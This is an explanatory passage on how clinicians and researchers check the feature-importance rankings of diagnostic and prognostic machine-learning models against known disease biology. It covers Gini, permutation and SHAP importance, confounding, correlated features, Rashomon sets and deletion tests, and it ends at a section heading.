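# Checking feature importance rankings in clinical machine-learning models against known disease biology

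## Importance rankings, and what clinicians check them against

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes in facts about a patient and outputs a number, usually the probability that the patient has a given disease. Each fact, such as a laboratory value, a diagnosis code, a prescription, or the patient's age, is called a feature. Developers build the model by running a fitting procedure on the records of past patients for whom a doctor has already recorded whether they had the disease. The procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match those diagnoses as closely as possible, but it does not distinguish features that are part of the disease process from features that are only correlated with the disease.

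Software can then order the features by how much the fitted model relies on them. Clinicians compare the top of this importance ranking with the known biology of the disease. They find it reassuring when a diabetes model relies on blood glucose rather than the name of the ward.

Clinicians check prognostic models, which predict future events, in the same way. In *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, Grout, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used the records of about 50 million patients in the United States. They predicted who would have a heart attack or receive a first diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) within three years. They then showed a clinician the features that had contributed most. Many looked right, such as tobacco dependence for COPD, but chest X-rays for COPD and fall-risk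 assessments for heart attacks looked odd.

### Measuring accuracy

The usual measure of accuracy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Grout and colleagues' diabetes model reached 0.92.

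A doctor needs a yes or a no to act on, so someone must choose a threshold above which the model's output counts as yes. Plain accuracy, the share of patients labelled correctly, is a poor guide for rare diseases. Only 0.43% of the patients in that diabetes test developed the disease, so a program that labelled everybody healthy would have been right more than 99% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of patients labelled correctly in each class. With two classes, it is the average of sensitivity (the share of sick patients labelled sick) and specificity (the share of healthy patients labelled healthy), so the program that labels everybody healthy scores 0.5.

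Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the classification threshold. In an example from *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), raising one model's threshold from 0.304 to 0.5 lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.679 to 0.624 but increased its plain accuracy from 0.678 to 0.737.

Both measures also depend on whose records go into the test. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, distinguish internal validation, which tests a model on the population that supplied its training data, from external validation, which tests it on new patients from another place or time. Scores can be much lower in external validation. Grout and colleagues trained a diabetes model without any patients from Maryland. It scored 0.92 on people like those it was trained on and 0.83 in Maryland, where records were shorter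 and diabetes was about twice as common.

### Four ways to make a ranking

The oldest method ranks features by their coefficients in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds up the results. Logistic regression, long the standard in medicine, turns that sum into a probability. Features with larger coefficients rank higher, provided the analyst has first put all features on a common scale, since the coefficient for age in years is a tenth of the coefficient for age in decades. The ranking can also mislead when a feature's relationship with the outcome is curved, because the model assumes a straight line. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body-mass index. As the relationship with body-mass index became more curved, the linear model began to give weight to features that had played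 no part in the outcome.

Tree models split patients into groups with questions such as "is glucose above 7?", and a random forest combines many such trees. A good split leaves the groups less mixed than before. The common measure of mixing is Gini impurity, which equals 2*p*(1 − *p*) for a group in which a share *p* of patients are sick. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have diabetes, and a split on glucose produces two groups of 50, one with 40 cases and one with 10. Impurity falls from 0.5 to 0.32, and this reduction of 0.18 counts toward the importance of glucose. A feature's impurity importance is the total of these reductions over every split that uses it, across all the trees.

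Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, attribute the popularity of Gini importance to its simplicity and speed, but the measure has a known bias. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, trained random forests on five useless features, one continuous and the others with two to twenty categories. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the Gini ranking favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories, because features with more possible split points have more chances to look useful by luck. This matters in a hospital, where blood tests take many values and much of a patient's history is yes or no. In *Development and Internal Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model*, a study of self-injury among adolescents with depression, creatinine (a kidney test) and two thyroid tests ranked third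 to fifth of 67 features by Gini importance, while a previous suicide attempt ranked tenth. The bias could have produced this order, but the ranking alone is not enough to prove it.

Permutation importance works on any kind of model. The analyst measures the model's error, shuffles one feature's values among the patients so that each gets somebody else's, and measures the error again without refitting anything. In the notation of Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, the importance of feature *j* is

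$$FI_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

where *L* is the penalty for a wrong prediction, *Y* the true diagnosis, *f* the model, $\tilde{X}_j$ the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ all the others. Some researchers divide instead of subtracting. On the ratio scale of Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, a value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error and a value of 1 means that it changes nothing.

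SHAP values start from a single patient. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features, and the winnings are the gap between this patient's prediction and the average one. The analyst reveals the features one at a time, notes how far each moves the expected prediction, and averages over every order in which the features could appear:

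$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S^R)\big]$$

*M* is the number of features, *R* one order, $S^R$ the set of features revealed before feature *i* in that order, and *v* the expected prediction when only those features are known. A value of 0.04 means that the feature raised this patient's probability by four percentage points compared with the average. To rank features for the whole model, the analyst drops the signs and averages over all *n* patients:

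$$I_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big|\phi_i^{(k)}\big|$$

An invented diabetes model with three yes-or-no features shows both calculations. Everybody starts at a risk of 10%. Raised glucose adds 40 points, being over 60 adds 20, and obesity adds 20 but only in patients whose glucose is raised. Half the patients have each feature, the features are independent of one another, and the predicted risks are correct. The average prediction is then 45%. A patient with all three features gets 90%, which leaves 45 points to share out:

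| Order of revealing | Glucose | Over 60 | Obesity |
|---|---|---|---|
| glucose, age, obesity | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| glucose, obesity, age | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| age, glucose, obesity | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| age, obesity, glucose | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| obesity, glucose, age | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| obesity, age, glucose | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **27.5** | **10** | **7.5** |

Repeating this for every combination of features and averaging the absolute values gives 25 for glucose, 10 for age and 5 for obesity.

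For permutation importance, the penalty here is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for diabetes, 0 for none). The average penalty is 0.17 before shuffling. Shuffling age gives half the patients the wrong value and moves their predicted risk by 0.20, so the average penalty grows by half of 0.20², or 0.02. The same calculation gives 0.13 for glucose and 0.01 for obesity. The order matches the SHAP order, but glucose is now thirteen times as important as obesity instead of five times. When features are correlated, as most clinical features are, the order can change too.

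Ewald and colleagues note that the SHAP ranking uses the model's predictions but not the true diagnoses, so a feature that the model uses badly can still rank high. Permutation importance would rank it lower. The SHAP ranking also averages each feature's effect across patients, which hides rare, strong effects. In a model of death risk built on 14,407 Americans, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found features with a low overall rank that were extremely important for a few individuals. A rare but decisive sign of a disease can therefore rank low even in a sensible model.

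### The reference list

Clinicians compare the rankings with a reference list of features that medicine links to the disease. Diagnostic criteria supply the findings doctors use to recognise the disease, such as glucose above a set level. Guidelines add risk factors and complications. A panel of experts can rate features one by one, which brings in the panel's habits as well as its practical knowledge. Genetic databases link gene variants to diseases and provide evidence about causes, but they are most useful for models whose features are genes or proteins.

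Researchers need to list the features they expect before anyone sees the ranking, because a knowledgeable reader can find a reason for almost any feature afterwards. Zhou, Luo and Du (2026), in *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, ranked features by mean absolute SHAP value in models that detect a thickened heart chamber from three different sets of electrocardiogram (ECG) measurements. In one set, the top feature was the duration of a wave that traditional criteria do not emphasise, and they connected it to research on how a thickened heart recovers between beats. In another, it was a measurement from an ECG lead that they said doctors often overlook, and they suggested that the lead deserves more attention. Age ranked in the top five for all three sets, and they cited epidemiology to explain it. Each explanation may well be correct, but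 it is hard to think of an ECG measurement that could not have been explained in a similar way. The diagnoses in the data also came from cardiologists reading ECGs, so part of the agreement with ECG textbooks came from how the data were labelled.

In the study by Grout and colleagues, the clinician reviewed the top features and suggested changes, and the team retrained the model, repeating this until the clinician was satisfied. The final agreement can't count as a finding because it was the condition for stopping. The procedure did work as a way to find faults. Blood-pressure drugs near the top of the hypertension ranking pointed to patients who were apparently already being treated but lacked the diagnosis code. Removing them lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.924 to 0.922, but made the estimate more realistic.

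Choosing a ranking method requires the same discipline. Ewald and colleagues cite an experiment in which practitioners chose among explanation methods largely by superficial criteria, including whether the output matched their prior intuition.

A fixed list also lets researchers work out what luck alone would give. If 40 of 782 features are on it, a random top ten contains half a match on average. (Finer measures of agreement between lists exist, and tests with a known answer make use of them.)

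### Six types of feature

Asking whether a feature is related to the disease is too coarse a check for most real rankings. The example below is an invented top ten for a model that diagnoses type 2 diabetes.

| Rank | Feature | Type | Why it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fasting glucose | Sign | Doctors define the disease by it |
| 2 | Metformin prescription | Treatment | Doctors give it to people with diabetes |
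| 3 | Body-mass index | Cause | Excess weight raises the risk |
| 4 | Glucose tests in the past year | Record-process feature | Doctors test when they suspect diabetes |
| 5 | Enlarged prostate | Age-linked condition | It and diabetes both become common with age |
| 6 | Thirst and frequent urination | Sign | High glucose produces both |
| 7 | Protein in the urine | Consequence | Diabetes damages the kidneys |
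| 8 | Parent with diabetes | Cause | It reflects inherited risk |
| 9 | Sample sent from the diabetes clinic | Record-process feature | The clinic mostly sees people with diabetes |
| 10 | Damage to the retina | Consequence | Diabetes damages small blood vessels |

The number of matches depends heavily on the reference list. Diagnostic criteria that cover glucose and symptoms match two of the ten features, and a list of risk factors matches a different two. A textbook chapter that also covers complications matches six, or seven if it mentions metformin.

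Metformin and the clinic's samples are the worst entries for a model meant to find undiagnosed diabetes, because they mostly appear after somebody has made or suspected the diagnosis. Using such information is called label leakage. The enlarged prostate code, by contrast, predicts diabetes because it is a proxy, or stand-in, for age. Age is a confounder because it affects both conditions and so makes them tend to occur together.

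Features often fit two types at once. The fall-risk assessment in the heart-attack model is a record-process feature, since it shows that a nurse filled in a form, but Grout and colleagues suspect that it also served as a proxy for old age and frailty. Published rankings also include treatments. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* describes a model for intensive-care patients with *E. coli* infections in which sedative use was among the five most influential features. The model in *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction* used blood markers, age-related indicators and a record of whether women had attended screening.

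### Three questions in one check

A clinician who objects to enlarged prostate as an important feature could be doubting the ranking, the model's performance elsewhere, or the feature's role in the disease. Each doubt calls for different evidence.

Whether a ranking describes the model correctly is a technical question that medical knowledge does not settle. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body-mass index, to predict death within five years. One version of SHAP gave body-mass index no credit, which is correct for a feature the model never received. Another version gave it some credit because it is correlated with features that were in the model. The two versions differ in how they fill in features whose values are withheld during the calculation, and *Local Additive Feature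 Attribution* (2026) points out that the mathematics behind SHAP does not determine this choice. Chen and colleagues defend both versions, for different purposes. In a simulation with 1,000 genes, of which 40 determined the outcome, the version that spreads credit across correlated features found more of the true genes, but it can mislead a clinician who wants to know what a particular model relies on.

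Even a correct ranking describes only one model. Fisher and colleagues stress that another analyst's model may predict almost as well while relying on entirely different features.

An external test is needed to show whether the model will work on new patients. A fall-risk form may predict heart attacks well in hospitals that fill it in but fail in one that does not. A list of medically plausible features doesn't guarantee that a model will work on new patients either. The heart models of Zhou and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.986 with features that cardiologists would recognise, but only on records from the same dataset as the training data.

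Determining whether a feature is part of the disease requires evidence from outside the model, such as experiments, genetics or knowledge of the mechanism. A ranking can accurately describe the model, and the model can make accurate predictions for its patients, while both suggest something false about biology. The standard example is a pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping*, a paper on early cognitive decline, reports that walking speed was one of its model's predictive features but warns that this does not show that making people walk faster would change their outcome.

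A model's accuracy is a weak guide to whether its top-ranked features are the ones that matter. In *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) simulated patients with 20 features in a known order of importance, then made the model less accurate by removing either patients or features. Removing patients scrambled the ranking, quickly once the AUROC fell below about 0.8, but removing features left the remaining ones in the right order even at an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.7. Results from six real medical datasets were less clear. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant in only two datasets, and in opposite directions. The number of patients behind a ranking is therefore worth checking alongside the AUROC, and a mediocre AUROC is not by itself a reason to discard the ranking.

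## Why an accurate model can rank features implausibly

A model built on data from many patients can have a high AUROC and still rank features near the top that no textbook links to the disease. Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Small invented populations show it best, because whoever invents them knows what each feature really does.

### Prediction does not need causes

Model training gives weight to any feature that helps separate sick patients from healthy ones. Thirst does not cause diabetes, but a model for detecting undiagnosed diabetes would be less accurate without it. Symptoms, complications and treatments often predict a disease better than its causes do, because they result from already having it.

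A genuine cause can also rank low. If every patient in a dataset smokes, smoking cannot help to tell them apart, however many of them it has made ill. Fisher and colleagues worked out what a causal reading of permutation importance would require. The model must predict the true average outcome for each kind of patient, and the recorded features must include everything that affects both the exposure and the outcome. If the exposure also has the same effect δ on everybody, their result reduces to

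$$MR = 1 + \frac{2p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where *MR* is the factor by which shuffling the exposure multiplies the model's error, *p* is the share of patients exposed and σ² is the variation in outcome that the model cannot explain. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for an exposure that half the patients share and about 0.01 for one that affects 1% of them. With the same effect on each patient, the rare exposure adds about 25 times less to the ratio. So even under ideal conditions, the ranking mixes how much a cause matters with how common it is, and clinical records rarely come near those conditions.

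### Age and the cataract that predicts another disease

A hypothetical dataset contains 1,000 younger patients, of whom 2% have some disease and 10% have a cataract, and 1,000 older patients, of whom 20% have the disease and 60% have a cataract. Within each age group, cataract and the disease are independent.

| | Younger | Older | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with cataract | 100 | 600 | 700 |
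| Of these, with the disease | 2 | 120 | 122 |
| Patients without cataract | 900 | 400 | 1,300 |
| Of these, with the disease | 18 | 80 | 98 |

Within either age group, cataract makes no difference to the risk of the disease. Across all patients, the disease affects 122 of the 700 with cataract (17.4%) and 98 of the 1,300 without (7.5%), so the last column on its own would suggest that cataract more than doubles the risk. A model given only cataract status reaches an AUROC of 0.61. A model given only the age group reaches 0.73, and so does a model given both.

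An ideal model would therefore ignore cataract once it had age, but real models often use both, partly because their information about age is imperfect. Suppose the older group consists of 500 people in their sixties, with 10% disease and 40% cataract, and 500 people in their eighties, with 30% disease and 80% cataract. The group totals are the same as before. But if age is recorded only as "over 60", cataract now helps to identify the people in their eighties, and the disease affects 23.3% of the older patients with cataract against 15% of those without. The same happens when exact age is a poor measure of frailty. Random forests also use cataract because each split considers only a random subset of features, which sometimes excludes age.

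The importance of a feature depends on what else the developers recorded. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) show this effect in data on loan defaults. The share of a borrower's accounts that carried a balance looked clearly important when it was the only feature. After they added other features, its estimated importance was no longer distinguishable from zero, while an external risk score stayed important throughout. Many age-linked conditions would look important in the same way in a hospital dataset without a good measure of age or frailty.

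Cataract is associated with the disease but adds nothing to a good model. A feature can also be indispensable to a model despite having no association with the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model needs age to interpret the reading. In an illustration with invented numbers, healthy people have a pressure of 120 at age 40 and 140 at age 70, and the disease adds 15 at either age. A 40-year-old with a reading of 135 therefore has the disease, while a 70-year-old with a reading of 140 does not. If the disease is equally common at both ages, age alone has an AUROC of 0.5, blood pressure alone has 0.75, and the two together have 1.

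Statisticians call a feature like age a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues report that permutation importance and both common versions of SHAP can assign importance to suppressors. They conclude that clinicians cannot straightforwardly use such rankings to approve or reject a model, because a suppressor will often look wrong to an expert. A related paper, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), tentatively defines a feature as important if it is statistically associated with the outcome. That definition would include cataract and exclude age in the blood-pressure example, whereas a good model would use age and ignore cataract. It is therefore better suited to finding markers of disease than to auditing a model. The objection to expert checks holds under either definition, because a clinician who removed age on the grounds that the disease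 is no more common in older people would damage a model that was working properly.

### Features that share credit

Kidney function affects several blood tests, including creatinine, urea and cystatin C. Suppose a model with only one of these tests gives it an importance of 0.6, measured by mean absolute SHAP value, and gives smoking, which is unrelated to the tests, an importance of 0.3. If the developers add the other two tests, and all three carry almost the same information, a linear model may divide the original coefficient equally among them. Each test then has an importance of 0.2, and smoking ranks first. Kidney function matters as much to the model as before, but the ranking splits its importance across three tests.

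Permutation importance shrinks even faster, because in a linear model it depends on the square of the coefficient. A third of the coefficient means a ninth of the importance, so 0.6 becomes about 0.07 for each test. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derived the general formula for *p* equally useful features with a correlation of *c* between each pair:

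$$I = 2\left(\frac{\tau}{1 - c + pc}\right)^2$$

Here τ is the covariance of each feature with the outcome, and all features have a variance of 1. If three features have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, each has about an eighth of the importance it would have if they were uncorrelated. Negative correlation increases importance. If two useful features have a correlation of −0.5, each has four times the importance it would have if they were uncorrelated, because each predicts the outcome better when the model also has the other.

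Gregorutti and colleagues give an example with two features that each have a τ of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, plus four independent features with a τ of 0.6. Their formula gives an importance of 0.27 for each of the two better features and 0.72 for each of the four weaker ones, so the two most informative features rank fifth and sixth. The derivation assumes a numerical outcome and normally distributed data. They had no such formula for yes-or-no diagnoses and used simulations instead.

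Correlated features do not always share credit equally. The lasso, a linear method that sets many coefficients to zero, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, falls somewhere between equal sharing and the lasso. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) presents a simplified theory in which the feature that happens to enter first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of an equally good feature whose correlation with it is ρ, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. When the paper's theory was tested with boosted trees on simulated data, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth, so the formula overstates the effect considerably.

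Individual laboratory tests are often the wrong unit for comparing a model's ranking with a clinician's reference list. If creatinine is on the list and the lasso happened to keep urea instead, a strict count records a mismatch that has no medical meaning. Shuffling all the kidney tests together, which Fisher and colleagues' definition allows, measures how much the model relies on the group.

### True to the model or true to the data

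When features are correlated, a SHAP ranking also depends on which version of the method the analyst uses. The interventional (or marginal) version draws the values not yet revealed from the whole population, as if the features were unrelated. The conditional (or observational) version draws them from patients who resemble the patient being explained on the features already revealed.

The cataract population shows how far apart they can be. Take a model that uses only the age group and predicts a risk of 2% for younger patients and 20% for older ones. The average prediction is 11%. An older patient with a cataract gets 20%, which leaves nine percentage points to explain. The interventional version gives all nine to age, since changing the cataract entry never changes the output. The conditional version considers both orders of revealing:

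- If age comes first, it accounts for all nine points and cataract for none.
- If cataract comes first, the expected prediction rises from 11% to 17.4%, because 600 of the 700 patients with cataract are older. Cataract gets 6.4 points and age gets the remaining 2.6.

The average is 3.2 points for cataract and 5.8 for age. Over all 2,000 patients, the mean absolute value is 2.3 points for cataract and 7.8 for age. Cataract therefore appears in the ranking even though the model does not use it. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives a similar two-feature example and calls the conditional result misleading.

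The interventional version mixes feature values freely, so it runs the model on implausible patients, such as a man with a positive pregnancy test. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots these artificial cases for a pair of correlated features, and some lie well outside the training data, where the model has to extrapolate. Ordinary permutation importance has the same problem because shuffling also breaks up natural combinations. The conditional version avoids it but, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out, needs an additional model of how the features are related, and that model may be wrong.

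Specialists disagree about which version should be the default. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one for work on risk management. Chen and colleagues defend both, calling the interventional version "true to the model" and the conditional version "true to the data", a useful distinction for clinical work. To test the first label, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and replaced each applicant's top-ranked features with average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one, because the interventional ranking lists only features that the model uses.

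A clinician who wants to know whether a model uses the ward code should therefore ask for the interventional ranking. A researcher looking for markers of disease may prefer the conditional ranking, or a model that spreads credit across correlated features. Chen and colleagues note that the elastic net, a relative of the lasso, does this because it tends to keep such features together. The conditional ranking can also help reveal dependence on a variable that isn't an input. For example, a model without age among its inputs may still track age closely through cataracts and hearing loss, but an interventional ranking would list only those conditions.

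Permutation importance also has a conditional form. Fisher and colleagues suggest shuffling a feature only among patients who match on all the others, which in the cataract example means swapping cataract entries between patients in the same age group. The resulting score measures how much the model relies on information that only this feature supplies. Exact matches become rare with more than a few features, so in practice analysts have to approximate.

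### Equally accurate models with different rankings

If two features carry identical information, a model that uses only the first is as accurate as one that uses only the second, but the two models rank the features in opposite order. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) gives this as the simplest example of a Rashomon set, which is the set of all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as the best one.

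Fisher and colleagues proposed reporting the whole range of importance across such a set. They call it model class reliance:

$$MCR_- = \min_{L(f)\,\le\,L_0+\epsilon} MR(f), \qquad MCR_+ = \max_{L(f)\,\le\,L_0+\epsilon} MR(f)$$

A model *f* counts as good if its average error *L*(*f*) is no more than ε above *L*₀, the error of a chosen reference model, and *MR*(*f*) is the same shuffling ratio as before. If the lower end of the range of *MR*(*f*) across good models is well above 1, every good model relies on the feature, and if the upper end is close to 1, none relies on it much. If the range starts at 1 and extends far above it, good models differ widely in how much they rely on the feature, so its position in any single ranking reflects that model more than the disease.

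They applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending for American courts and whose formula is secret. They fitted their own models to the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Across the good models in the class, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on age, prior offences and type of charge ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. So every good model relied on the second group, while at least one could ignore race and sex. Extending this result to COMPAS itself requires assuming that some good model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

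When a disease is uncommon, a loose tolerance ε can admit even a model that uses no features. In the cataract population, the average squared error is 0.0898 for the best model that uses age, 0.0957 for the best model that uses only cataract, and 0.0979 for a model that gives everybody a risk of 11%. Under a tolerance of 10%, roughly what Fisher and colleagues used, all three count as good, and the range for age starts at 1. Under a tolerance of 5%, the last two drop out. Every remaining model must use age, but the range for cataract still starts at 1.

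Later researchers made such ranges easier to compute and examined how much they matter in practice. *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (2021) applied the idea to intensive-care records and found that the ranking averaged over 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions differed from the best single model's ranking. Some of the nearly optimal models relied heavily on creatinine. *A novel interpretable machine learning system to generate clinical risk scores* (2022) randomly sampled near-optimal models with coefficients close to the best model's, then pooled their importances as a meta-analysis pools trials to give each feature an average importance and an interval.

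A single model's feature ranking can be much more misleading on one dataset than on another. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the rankings from the best tree and from 10,000 near-optimal trees, using a measure that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The agreement was 0.71 for a diabetes dataset but −0.22 for a banking dataset. Using even 100 trees instead of one raised the agreement to 0.89 and 0.64.

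Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking can always reflect the model it describes, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every pair of features in order. If one good model relies more on creatinine and another relies more on urea, any fixed list that orders the two will contradict one of the models. When two features are interchangeable, retraining is about as likely to reverse their order as to keep it, and the measured reversal rate on a breast-cancer dataset was 48%. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP importances over about 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the difference is small compared with its variation. A clinician could use such a list directly by ignoring the order of tied features.

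However, an average of importances over retrained models can be stable and still reflect an arbitrary choice that nobody reported. For *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) trained 10,000 logistic regressions to tell tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. The models differed in regularisation, a coefficient-shrinking penalty whose strength the analyst chooses. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest. The gene *HMGCS2* was in the top 50 of the strongly regularised models in 73 of 100 splits of the data, but never in the top 50 of the weakly regularised ones. Bensmail then simulated analysts who average importances over a range of settings. The averaged list resembled that of one of the fitted models, but which one depended on where the analyst had centred the range. *HMGCS2* appeared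 in none of 50 simulated reports.

All these methods compare models built from the same recorded features. Donnelly and colleagues extend the ranges to account for unrecorded features. The analyst supplies an upper limit on how poorly the recorded features alone could predict the outcome, and the method returns the lowest and highest importance compatible with that limit. The range is guaranteed only if the limit is correct, and the analyst cannot determine the limit from the data.

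### What deletion should do

One way to test a suspicious feature is to delete it, retrain the model and see whether accuracy falls. Fisher and colleagues call the result algorithm reliance, because it compares two models produced by the same fitting procedure. It does not measure how much the original model relied on the feature. With COMPAS, removing race and sex left a model whose error was 0.94 times that of the full one, so accuracy did not fall. Yet shuffling those two features could multiply the error of equally good models by anywhere from 1.00 to 1.56, depending on the model.

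The effect of deleting a feature depends on what information the remaining features can supply. To illustrate this, we can add four more age-linked conditions to the cataract example. Each is as common as cataract (10% in younger and 60% in older patients) and is independent of everything else within an age group.

| Features available to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Age group and all five conditions | 0.73 |
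| Age group only | 0.73 |
| All five conditions, without age | 0.71 |
| Four conditions, without age | 0.70 |
| Cataract only | 0.61 |

Cataract is redundant once the model includes age, so deleting it, or all five conditions, should leave accuracy unchanged. If the original model assigned cataract some importance, that importance should shift to age, and the ranking will look more plausible even though the model is no better.

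An important feature can seem unimportant when other features act as proxies for it. In this example, age carries all the real information, but deleting it lowers the AUROC only from 0.73 to 0.71, because five conditions together reveal a patient's age group quite well. The model retrained without age still depends on it indirectly, with an average predicted risk of 17.6% for older patients and 4.4% for younger ones, compared with 20% and 2% before. Deleting cataract, one of the five conditions, from this model lowers the AUROC by less than 0.01, because the other four remain. Someone who tested the conditions one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, although removing all five from the model without age would reduce it to guessing.

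In the blood-pressure example, deleting blood pressure lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.5, and deleting age lowers it to 0.75. A large loss shows that the deleted feature supplied information the other features lacked, but that information need not be medical. Deleting the name of the clinic that sent the sample could cause an equally large loss if most of that clinic's patients have the disease.

For a linear model the link between proxies and deletion has a simple form. Let the outcome depend on one feature with coefficient β, and let a second feature, with no effect of its own, have a correlation of ρ with the first. Both have a variance of 1. Then:

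- shuffling the first feature raises the squared error by 2β², whatever the correlation;
- deleting it and refitting raises the squared error by β²(1 − ρ²);
- the refitted model gives the second feature a coefficient of ρβ.

With β = 1 and a correlation of 0.9, shuffling the first feature raises the mean squared error by 2, while deleting it and refitting the model raises the error by only 0.19. Refitting also raises the second feature's coefficient from 0 to 0.9. Most of the dependence on the first feature now appears under the second feature in the ranking, where a reader may not recognise it.

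Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, call this correlation bias. They propose estimating how much worse the model would predict without a feature if that feature were independent of the others, though this estimate has wider margins of error. When features are perfectly correlated, no estimate is possible. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that an analyst should then report that importance can't be estimated, because Shapley values would make all of these features look unimportant.

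Removing a feature and retraining the model may reduce accuracy only slightly even if the original model used that feature heavily, because the retrained model can get the same information from other features. The loss can also be small when a feature is decisive for only a few people. Suppose that a rare sign identifies 2% of the sick patients with certainty, and that without it the model ranks them no better than the other sick patients, with an AUROC of 0.80. Deleting the sign lowers the overall AUROC by 0.004, which most readers would dismiss.

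An analyst can check whether a model may still depend on a deleted feature by trying to predict that feature from the remaining ones. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* connects this approach with finding undesirable proxies. In the cataract example, a simple count of the five conditions separates older from younger patients with an AUROC of 0.96, so information about age is still available. To see whether the model uses it, an analyst can compare the model's predictions for older and younger patients, as with the 17.6% and 4.4% above.

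Deleting a feature also makes the old ranking out of date. In Gregorutti and colleagues' example with six features, removing one of the two correlated features raises the importance of the other from 0.27 to 0.98, moving it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. They recommend recalculating the ranking after every deletion. When they cut a model to two features in a simulation with six useful features among 200, the average error rate was 4% if they updated the ranking at each step and 23% if they kept the original. Lee and colleagues found a related pattern in real medical data. After they removed highly correlated features, the ranking of the others was generally more stable under further deletions, relative to the effect of removing patients.

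### Plausible features used for implausible reasons

A ranking that matches the reference list can be just as misleading. Importance scores have no sign, so a feature can match the list even when the model has reversed its effect. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective would have looked sensible to anyone who checked only whether lung disease was among its top features.

Legitimate features can also act as proxies. Fisher and colleagues point out that prior convictions reasonably predict reoffending, but they also act as a proxy for race where police arrest one group more readily than another. Many features in medical records play a similar double role. The oxygen ratio used in intensive care describes how well the lungs are working, but it exists only for patients whose doctors decided to take arterial blood.

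A developer can also produce a ranking that matches known biology without meaning to. If retraining can reverse the order of creatinine and urea, trying several settings and keeping the model with the most sensible ranking can be enough to produce a match. The accuracy figures don't show that this selection took place, since the discarded models may have predicted just as well.

A diabetes model can rank blood glucose first, as expected from the biology of the disease, even if it uses only whether glucose was measured and not the level. Suppose that doctors at a hospital measured glucose in 300 of 1,000 patients, mostly those they already suspected of having diabetes, and that the database stores a zero for everyone else. Of the 300, 90 have diabetes, and of the other 700, 7 do. A model can separate the group with a 30% risk from the group with a 1% risk by checking whether the stored value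 is above zero, and glucose would rank first. A plot of predicted risk against glucose would reveal the fault, because the risk would jump between zero and the lowest real reading and then stay flat, even at levels that define the disease.

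## Tests of ranking methods on diagnoses whose signs are known

An implausible feature may top a ranking because of a fault in the ranking method rather than in the model. Researchers can test a method on a diagnosis whose signs doctors have already written down. Electrocardiograms (ECGs) suit this test because cardiologists diagnose several heart conditions from a short list of measurements that software can take from the trace. Researchers also have to choose how to measure the agreement between the ranking and the list, and this choice can change the result.

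### Measures of agreement between lists

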